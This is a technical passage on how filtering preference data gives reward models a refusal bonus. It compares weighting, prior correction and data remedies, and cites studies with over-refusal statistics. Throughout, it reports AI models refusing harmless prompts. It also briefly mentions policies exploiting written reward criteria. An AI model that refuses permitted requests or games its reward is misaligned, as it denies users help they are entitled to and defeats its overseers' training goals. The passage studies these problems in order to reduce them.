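Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of prompts at three levels of alarming wording (0, 1 and 2), and the reward model can represent the reward gap between refusals and answers only as a straight line across those levels. Judges strongly prefer an answer at levels 0 and 1 and slightly prefer a refusal at level 2. The table shows the gaps the model would fit with unlimited data.

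| Wording | Judges' true gap | Weighting, any ratio | Prior correction, ratio 5 | Prior correction, ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | −3.00 | −4.32 | −3.94 | −3.54 |
| Level 1 | −3.00 | −2.03 | −1.93 | −1.83 |
| Level 2 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.07 | −0.11 |

No straight line fits all three gaps. Weighting gives the same compromise line whatever the filter did, and that line ranks the refusal first at level 2, as judges do. Prior correction gives a different line for each ratio, and at a ratio of 20 it ranks the answer first at level 2. The selected data contain far fewer compliant wins, which changes how the fit trades off its errors, and subtracting a constant can't undo that change. In the oatmeal example, weighting would also restore the sign of the slope in a large sample, which prior correction can't do.

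Scott (2006), in *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*, doubts that many people would be satisfied with a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of sample sizes. But he also shows that fitting with population weights isn't always more useful. In one example, he fits a straight line to a slightly curved relationship between a risk factor and the log-odds of disease. The slope is 1.89 with population weights and 2.61 with equal weights for cases and controls. Both slopes are correct, but the first applies to people at higher risk and the second to people closer to the average.

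Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, therefore concluded that the usual belief that weighting is more robust is "not always justified". Scott recommends fitting the model both ways. If the coefficients are similar, the analyst can choose the more precise method, but a significant difference shows that the formula is wrong. A developer could similarly train one reward model with weights and another with offsets, then compare their refusal gaps on held-out pairs. A difference between the gaps would be meaningful only if it exceeded the usual variation between training runs.

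Prior correction can also reach the population fit if the analyst designs the selection for that purpose. Fithian and Hastie first fit a rough pilot model, then keep each data point with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. If the pilot gives refusals a 20% chance of winning on some prompt, they would keep a refusal win with probability 0.8 and a compliant win with probability 0.2. The selection ratio on that prompt is then 4, so they subtract ln 4. With a good enough pilot, this leads to the same fit as the full dataset even if the formula is wrong. If the formula is right, the variance is exactly twice that of the full dataset, no matter how few points remain.

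### What large weights cost

The advantage of weighting comes with a large loss of precision when a few pairs carry most of the weight. The next table shows both measures of precision for the filters from the running example, all of which keep the 200 refusal wins.

| Compliant wins kept | Weight of each | Pairs kept | Effective sample size | Standard error of a single corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
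| 800 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 2 | 600 | 556 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 4 | 400 | 294 | 0.10 |
| 160 | 5 | 360 | 238 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 20 | 240 | 62 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 100 | 208 | 12 | 0.36 |

The last column applies to both corrections, because they give the same estimate when there is only one gap to fit. Weighting is less precise than prior correction when the model also has to learn how the gap varies between prompts. With eight compliant wins, all the model's information about prompts where answering is better comes from those eight examples, each counted 100 times.

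Scott illustrates the size of this loss with two medical studies and a simulation. In a study of meningitis in Auckland with about 250 sick and 250 healthy children, the weighted estimates were about 50% efficient, meaning an unweighted analysis could match their precision with half the data. In a study of brain cancer, they were less than 20% efficient. In a simulated example with 200 cases and 200 controls, population weighting was only 16% efficient and had a larger mean squared error than the unweighted method, even when Scott took the population fit as the right answer.

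These studies sampled cases at hundreds or thousands of times the rate of controls. A common rule of thumb is that the largest weight should be no more than ten times the smallest. In Scott's simulated example, applying this limit raised efficiency from 16% to 70%.

Limiting the weights leaves part of the refusal bonus in the reward model. If the selection ratio is 100 and the developer limits the weights to 10, a bonus of ln 10, or 2.30, remains. This bonus acts as an intercept. Epidemiologists can usually ignore a slightly wrong intercept because they mostly want slopes, but the error matters more in a reward model. The developer can combine the two methods by removing the remaining bonus with an offset of ln 10.

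King and Zeng usually prefer weighting if the population share is known, as long as the analyst corrects the standard errors, which ordinary software gets badly wrong for weighted data. Scott warns of "a very heavy price" for sticking rigidly to population weights. The disagreement is partly about sample size, since a large sample can make up for some loss of precision but not for a wrong formula. For a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs, weighting seems the better default at ratios up to about 10, with an offset for any remainder above that.

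### The target population and the cost of errors

Weights correct for the developer's filtering, but the original pool may itself be unrepresentative. If the 1,000 pairs came from red-team prompts, the corrected reward reflects judges' preferences on those prompts. This limitation matters most when the reward model is misspecified.

In the earlier example of a reward model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the fitted gap was −0.10 when the two were equally common. If only one in ten of these requests from real users is harmful, weighting the pairs to match changes the gap to −1.86, so the reward model even more strongly favours answering harmful requests. This is the best fit to user traffic, but a developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might reasonably reject it.

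That developer might be tempted to keep the biased data as a form of caution. Suppose that one harmful answer is as bad as L needless refusals, and let p be the probability that refusing is the right response. Refusing has the lower expected cost if p · L is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently if

ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln L > 0

A developer who considers a harmful answer L times as bad as a needless refusal should add ln L to the log-odds in favour of refusing. A filter with a selection ratio of 5 has the same effect on the ranking as setting L to 5.

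It's still better to correct the probabilities first and add the margin afterwards. The developer can then set a large margin for questions about weapons and none for questions about medicines, and can change either without retraining the reward model. A margin that comes from a filter depends on how many compliant wins the reviewers happened to drop in each topic. The filter also distorts the model's estimates of how often judges prefer a refusal, which other parts of the system may use.

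Judges who compare an answer with a refusal may already have weighed the potential harm, in which case adding ln L counts it twice. In policy training, the margin multiplies the odds of refusing, as a refusal bonus does, rather than acting as a sharp threshold. A margin of ln 5 makes those odds 25 times as high at strength 2. A developer who wants a fixed rule could apply it to the corrected probabilities outside the reward.

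### Networks that can fit every training pair

Weighting may have little effect on a large neural network, because the theory assumes that the model has to compromise between observations, and a large network may be able to rank every training pair correctly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained several kinds of network with weights between the classes that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough training most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

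Weights matter less as the model's margins grow, because of the form of the loss function. If the model ranks a pair correctly by a large margin m, the pair's influence on the parameter update is roughly w · e^(−m), where w is its weight. A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 5, or about 1.61. That is a large change when margins are around 1 or 2, but it hardly matters once they have grown to 20. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally, using the solutions that gradient descent tends towards when a model can separate its training data.

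Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, since it limits how far the margins can grow. But that effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments on artificial data and small images, with similar results.

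Logit adjustment during training has the same problem. With the offset in the loss, a refusal win with a large margin m has a gradient of about e^(−m)/k, and a compliant win with the same margin has a gradient of about k · e^(−m). The offset acts like a pair of weights with a ratio of k², so its effect should fade as the effect of weights does. Subtracting ln k after training doesn't depend on the margins, but it is correct only if the network learned the full bonus, and a network that has memorised its training pairs may not have.

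All three corrections therefore work best if the reward model learns how often refusals win on similar prompts and training stops before it memorises individual verdicts. Reward models may be close to this, because developers often train them for only a single pass through the data. The reweighting by Wang and colleagues also had a large effect, though some of their weights reversed the labels, which would matter even in a network that fits every pair. A developer can test a correction by training with and without it. If it worked, the average gap on unfiltered mixed pairs should fall by about ln k.

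### A correction for a different shift

Researchers have also used importance weighting in RLHF to account for changes in the policy. As training proceeds, the policy's responses become less like those used to train the reward model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use weights to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current responses.

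They begin with ordinary RLHF. After 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons and give each one the weight

w = [π_new(chosen | x) · π_new(rejected | x)] / [π_old(chosen | x) · π_old(rejected | x)]

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the responses and π_new is the current one. Comparisons between responses that have become more likely under π_new get more weight. The method then continues training the policy against the new reward model, with the drift penalty measured from π_new. The cycle can be repeated, and it needs no new responses or labels.

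In the main experiments, a larger reward model, rather than human judges, labelled the training pairs and scored the results. On a summarisation task, the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model, meaning the share of its summaries that beat a reference summary, rose from 62.9% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to 73.6% after two rounds of retraining. A second model improved from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, two models each gained about three percentage points. In a further test with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

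Part of the improvement has nothing to do with the weights. Ackermann and colleagues separated the changes in a single run of the summarisation task:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with part of the training state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the drift penalty measured from the newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

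Moving the reference point of the drift penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to limit their variance. Even a comparison that had become a billion times as likely would count only about 2% more. The results show that the whole procedure works, but they are weak evidence for the weights in particular.

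The method wouldn't remove a refusal bonus. The full ratio of probabilities also contains the chance that judges prefer the chosen response, but Ackermann and colleagues assume this chance is the same before and after the policy changes, so it cancels. A comparison therefore gets the same weight whichever response won. In a dataset filtered at a ratio of 5, refusals would still win 55.6% of the borderline comparisons after the reweighting. If the biased reward had already made the policy refuse more often, the weights would give more influence to comparisons that involve refusals, which refusals win too often.

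A developer who faces both problems can multiply the two weights, since one corrects for which responses the judges compared and the other for which verdicts the filter kept. The product will usually vary more than either weight alone, so it makes sense to account for the selection ratio with an offset and use weights only for the policy change.

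## Correcting the problem by changing which data are collected

Weights and offsets can't help a developer who kept no comparisons that the compliant response won, so that developer has to collect new ones. New data can also reduce two problems that would remain even with a selection ratio of 1: stock wording that marks the winning response, and confusion between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

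### Refusals that never lost

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how missing outcomes ruined a training run at OpenAI. The researchers had added human safety comparisons to a large set of helpfulness comparisons, and the safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. Annotators collected four responses to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The policy was supposed to answer about 2,700 of the prompts, such as requests to classify hateful text, and to refuse about 2,700 others outright.

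The resulting policy refused every test prompt that it should have answered, and got a perfect score for safety. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data came with a badly rated refusal, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by about three to one. This imbalance arose because the annotators had produced too few refusals that could be rated badly, not because anyone had thrown out verdicts.

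If the reward model had treated all the prompts alike, and refusals had won three out of four comparisons with answers, it would have scored refusals ln 3, or 1.10, above answers. But it scored them almost equally on harmless prompts, so it had partly learned to tell the prompts apart. Mu and colleagues suggest that these nearly equal scores made the reward easier to exploit. That fits the covariance theorem, since strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring refusals even when the average refusal scores no higher than the average answer.

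The team replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50. The retrained policy answered 84.7% of harmless prompts in a human evaluation. Like NVIDIA's needless refusals for Nemotron 3 Nano, these refusals supply the missing outcomes, and they required no new ratings. But because the list was so short, the reward model may partly have learned to give low scores to those particular refusals instead of to needless refusals in general.

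### Scoring responses by rule

The repaired model was only the baseline for the method that Mu and colleagues were proposing. In that method, a language model checks each response against simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an inability to comply". The total reward is

total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

Here φᵢ is mainly the estimated probability that statement i is true of the response, and wᵢ is its weight. The rules depend on the kind of prompt, so a refusal can raise the reward on a harmful prompt and lower it on a harmless one. The team fitted the weights on synthetic responses with a known ranking, using a loss that is zero only if each better response scores at least 1 higher than any worse one. The team needed human labels for only 518 responses, which it used to tune the checks.

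In the human evaluation, researchers on the team compared three large policies without knowing which was which.

| Training | Harmless prompts answered | Replies without unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Helpfulness data and repaired human safety data | 84.7% | 100% |
| Helpfulness data and rules | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The rules nearly eliminated over-refusal but let some unsafe replies through. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, 96.0% of replies were safe with the rules, compared with 99.8% with human data. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because of a combined score that weights both errors equally. A developer worried about rare but serious harm might not accept that weighting.

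They also added the rules to reward models that already favoured refusing. With the repaired human data and a medium-sized policy, the rules cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points, from about 25% to 8%, but the share of safe replies also fell, from 99.3% to 96.2%. (An appendix table seems to have the column headings for these two measures swapped, so this reading follows the main text.) With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the rules cut over-refusal by about 10 percentage points and also improved safety.

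The rules can offset a refusal bonus of unknown size because the team fits the weights to the total reward, which includes any bias in the reward model. The rules impose the ranking that the written policy calls for, but they don't recover the judges' preference probabilities. They also depend on an accurate grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with larger graders over-refused less.

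### From correct refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has since changed what the reward measures. Its later models o1 and o3 learned to reason about written safety policies, but the reward still depended on whether they refused correctly. For GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a different reward:

r = h · s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question gets h = 0.9 and a refusal gets h = 0.2. Both are safe, so their rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. If the question is dangerous, a full answer has s = 0 and gets a reward of 0, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative might get a reward of 0.5.

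This design leaves no outcomes missing at the policy stage, because every response the policy produces gets a score, including a refusal of a harmless request. It also reduces the influence of stock wording, since a bare apology isn't very helpful. But any bias in the models that compute h and s carries over to the product.

OpenAI compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of replies safe with the new reward and 87% with refusal training. They found the reply from the model trained with the new reward more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the reply from the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. In a larger automated evaluation, helpfulness improved only slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts. It improved by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts, where explanations and alternatives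 replaced bare refusals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the new reward makes refusals more helpful than that it reduces needless refusals.

Other teams have kept explicit rules and added rewards for answering:

- *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 0.5 for safety on sensitive prompts and 1.0 for answering them, so a needless refusal forfeits the larger reward.
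- *SAVeR²* (2026) adds a set of harmless prompts on which the model earns its reward by reasoning about safety and concluding that it should answer.
- *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, tests a simple baseline in which refusing earns a reward only on harmful prompts.

Automated scoring doesn't guarantee a neutral reward. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an AI judge compared four responses to a harmless request. It gave the refusal 2.0, below the best answer (2.5) but above two answers that ignored the available files, although its instructions were to prefer helpful responses in borderline cases. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also warns that a policy can exploit the reward even when the scoring criteria are written down, for example by satisfying the safety criterion at the expense of helpfulness.

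### Removing the refusal statement

A developer can also keep the harmful prompts and rewrite the responses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safety response into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that follows it. They took four models with no prior instruction training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, whose responses contained the statement, the reason or both. They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples.

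The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered, first with 256 safety examples and then with 2,048.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% / 16% | 39% / 35% | 71% / 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% / 41% | 49% / 43% | 75% / 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% / 40% | 44% / 42% | 68% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% / 20% | 37% / 34% | 65% / 54% |

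More safety data generally made over-refusal worse, especially when the responses contained only a refusal statement. Models trained on responses containing only reasons answered the largest share of harmless prompts in every case. Reasons that named the requested action worked even better, raising Llama's share from 71% to 80% with 256 examples.

Training on reasons alone made the models slightly less safe. With 256 examples, the Llama model trained this way complied with 6% of the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 2% for the model trained on both parts. Mistral's rate rose from 0% to 6%, and the other two models changed by at most one point. With 512 examples, the reasons-only rate reached 12% for Mistral and 11% for Gemma, but with 2,048 examples it was no more than 4% for any model. Results on jailbreak tests were about the same with and without the statement.

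The length of the responses doesn't explain the benefit. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making the responses about as long as a refusal statement, Llama still answered 74% of the harmless prompts.

The problem also does not depend on apologetic words. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, and the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. The greeting appeared only in the safety examples, so it could mark a prompt as one to refuse just as well as an apology could. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the original wording raised Llama's share from 39% to 55% but did not help Gemma.

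In another experiment, they added refusal statements to responses only when the prompt contained a particular word, such as "drug" or "shoot". In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, this version answered fewer harmless prompts containing the word than any other version, and in the other two it tied for the fewest. Each test had only 50 prompts, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

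This remedy removes the spurious wording but, like training on ties, doesn't supply missing outcomes, since the data still contain no compliant responses to harmful prompts. Kim and Kim used supervised training, so their results don't show how the remedy would affect a reward model. If every winning refusal in the preference pairs shared some other marker, deleting the apologies probably wouldn't help much.

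*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tries to teach models more than refusal wording by training them to adopt a broader role as a safe assistant. One Qwen model fully refused 27.2% of harmless XSTest prompts after this training, compared with 40.0% after standard fine-tuning. For another model, the rate fell only from 41.2% to 38.0%.

### Separating prompts that look alike

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* targets the confusion between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. It starts from an approximate formula for what happens to one prompt, x′, when a model trains on another, x:

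change in refusal on x′ ∝ similarity(x′, x) · training signal from x

The similarity measures how strongly a parameter update for one prompt affects the model's output on the other. The Huawei team found high similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes both before and during safety training. They conclude that over-refusal starts with associations learned in pretraining.

The method adds a short stage before the usual safety training. The model receives 250 safe prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and 500 harmful prompts, all without responses. At a middle layer, a contrastive loss pushes the internal representations of the two groups apart and pulls those within each group together. The usual training then uses 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals.

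For comparison, the team also added the XSTest prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the usual training. Each cell gives the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts the model answered, then the share of its replies on harmful tests that were safe.

| Model | Usual safety training | Answered lookalikes added | Contrastive stage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
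| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

Using the lookalikes in the contrastive stage worked better than adding them as answered examples. But the contrastive stage also reduced Llama's knowledge, with accuracy falling from 56% to 51% on one set of science questions and from 45% to 39% on another.

The ablation varied the ratio of harmful prompts to lookalikes on the smallest model. Averaged over the four tests whose prompts weren't in the training data, the model answered 83.5% of harmless prompts at 1:1, 90.8% at 2:1, 86.0% at 3:1 and 84.0% at 5:1. The peak at 2:1 is doubtful because the ablation gives 93% on OR-Bench, while the main results give 83% for the same setting. With the lower figure, the average at 2:1 is about 88%. Safety stayed between 79% and 81%. The number of lookalikes was fixed, so the total amount of data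 changed with the ratio.

The mathematical argument for the method also has a gap. It requires the product of two vectors' lengths to be no larger than their inner product, but in fact it is never smaller. Pushing the representations apart therefore isn't guaranteed to lower the similarity that matters for training, although it did in the team's measurements, which used 25 prompts from each group.

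### Does over-refusal start in pretraining?

The pretraining and sampling explanations are compatible. In the formula, the effect of one example is a product, so the total effect on a harmless prompt depends both on how similar the training prompts are to it and on how many of them teach refusal.

For example, suppose the similarity between a harmful prompt and a lookalike is 0.6, the similarity between two lookalikes is 1, and all training signals are equally strong. Then 1,000 refused harmful prompts push the lookalikes towards refusal by 600 units. Adding 250 answered lookalikes reduces the push to 350 units, and adding 600 cancels it. If a contrastive stage lowers the similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes to 0.2, 200 answered lookalikes are enough to cancel the push.

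Pretraining can't fully explain why models refuse harmless prompts. Kim and Kim started from the same pretrained models and kept the same prompts, yet removing the refusal statement cut Llama's refusals of harmless prompts from 61% to 29%. At OpenAI, adding refusals that lost their comparisons turned a policy that refused every harmless prompt into one that answered most of them. But sampling isn't a complete explanation either, because adding 250 answered examples of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones didn't help Llama on OR-Bench, while the contrastive stage did. Xue and colleagues' results with matched prompts made from refusal triggers suggest that answered examples can work better when they closely resemble the harmful prompts.

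The two explanations lead to different predictions when a developer filters verdicts on the borderline prompts. The refusal bonus then arises on those prompts without having to spread from others. Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones should stop the bonus from spreading further but leave it in place where the developer filtered. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could train reward models at selection ratios of 1 and 5, each with and without the contrastive stage, and measure the refusal gap inside and outside the filtered topics.

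### Mixing 1,200 safety and 1,200 over-refusal examples

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, from November 2026, combines refusals with answers to alarming but harmless prompts. For the safety half, the team chose harmful prompts that together activated as many safety-related features inside a language model as possible. For the over-refusal half, one model rewrote each starting prompt until a guard model flagged it but a judge model still classified it as harmless. Another model then wrote a response that answered the harmless part and handled any risk carefully. A human reviewer found 91% of 200 sampled rewritten prompts suitable.

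The team chose the amounts by trial. With safety data alone, unsafe replies levelled off after about 1,000 examples. The next table shows the results when the team kept the number of safety examples at 1,200 and added over-refusal examples.

| Over-refusal examples | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 0.85% |
| 600 | 4.0% | 1.45% |
| 800 | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.10% |
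| 1,200 | 1.4% | 1.10% |
| 1,400 | 1.8% | 1.20% |

The team chose 1,200 safety and 1,200 over-refusal examples, partly because the set is small and balanced. The test had 500 harmless prompts, so the last two rows differ by two prompts. A mixture of 1,000 safety and 1,400 over-refusal examples did slightly better on harmless prompts (1.0%) and slightly worse on harmful ones (1.5%). The grid is stronger evidence that a broad range of mixtures works well than that one particular ratio is best.

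The 500 test prompts also came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts. On five outside tests, the Llama model trained on the final mixture still refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts. The team also trained that model on 2,400 examples of a single type.

| Training data | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 56.5% | 2.1% |
| Equal mixture | 27.7% | 4.4% |
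| Over-refusal examples only | 18.1% | 27.4% |

Mixing over-refusal examples with safety data made the model less inclined to refuse and better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Compared with training on safety data alone, the log-odds of refusing a harmless prompt fell by about 1.2, while the log-odds of a safe reply to a harmful prompt fell by about 0.8. Training only on over-refusal examples reduced refusals further, but the log-odds of a safe reply to a harmful prompt fell by 2.9, so the model became worse at telling the two apart.

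This remedy supplies missing outcomes by including answers to alarming prompts. It also reduces confusion if those prompts are similar enough to the harmful ones. The experiment used supervised training, so it provides no direct evidence about a refusal bonus in a reward model.

### Selection in the other direction

A developer who adds preference pairs because the answer beat a needless refusal is also selecting data by outcome. Each such pair lowers the selection ratio, and enough of them will push it below 1. The refusal bonus then becomes a penalty, and the reward model favours answering more than the judges do.

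In the running example, the developer kept all 200 refusal wins but only 160 of the 800 compliant wins. If the developer adds m similar pairs in which the answer wins,

fitted gap = ln[200 / (160 + m)]

| Pairs added | Effective selection ratio | Remaining refusal bonus | Predicted share won by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.61 | 55.6% |
| 40 | 4 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 240 | 2 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 640 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
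| 1,840 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 9% |

The right number of pairs to add depends on the judges' preferences. Here, refusal wins and compliant wins are equal after 40 added pairs, but most of the bonus remains, so equal wins are not the right target. On a topic where judges prefer refusing, adding the right number of pairs would leave refusals with most of the wins.

The added pairs also have to cover the topics that the filter distorted. In the earlier split between medicine and chemistry, all 380 compliant wins that the developer dropped were in chemistry. Adding 380 new ones in medicine would restore the overall totals, but it would change the gap in medicine from −1.39 to −2.05 and leave the full bonus in chemistry. Similarly, adding pairs about obviously harmless requests may not correct the distortion on borderline ones if the reward model can tell the two apart.

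### When to stop adding data

The most direct way to check whether the added pairs have removed the bias is to use a random sample of borderline prompts that never went through the filter. Judges compare a refusal with an answer to each prompt, and the developer keeps every verdict but trains on none of them. The developer can stop adding pairs when the reward model's predicted share of refusal wins matches the judges' share on each important topic, rather than after a set number of pairs. With 400 pairs in the sample and a true share of 20%, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. That is small enough to detect a remaining selection ratio of 2, which would raise the prediction to 33%.

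A test set of more over-refusal pairs would not reveal when the reward model had started to favour answers too much. The answer is preferred to the refusal in every such pair, so the model's score could keep improving long after that point.

The developer also has to test the policy, since optimisation can enlarge a small remaining bias. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together, across several families of tests. The developer needs both rates to decide whether to add another batch. If the batch lowers the log-odds of refusing by about the same amount on harmless and harmful prompts, it has only made the policy more likely to answer. More of the same data is then unlikely to help the policy distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the developer might try closely matched prompts or better reasons instead.

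*AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system that revises scoring rules during training, gives an example of a correction that went too far. A broad penalty on refusals had reduced generic refusals, but the model later gave overly direct answers to high-risk questions about drug doses. When refusals of harmless medical questions became a problem again, the system used a narrower correction. It rewarded standard guidance with advice on when to seek help, and penalised a refusal only if the request was clearly harmless and the reply offered neither next steps nor a reason.
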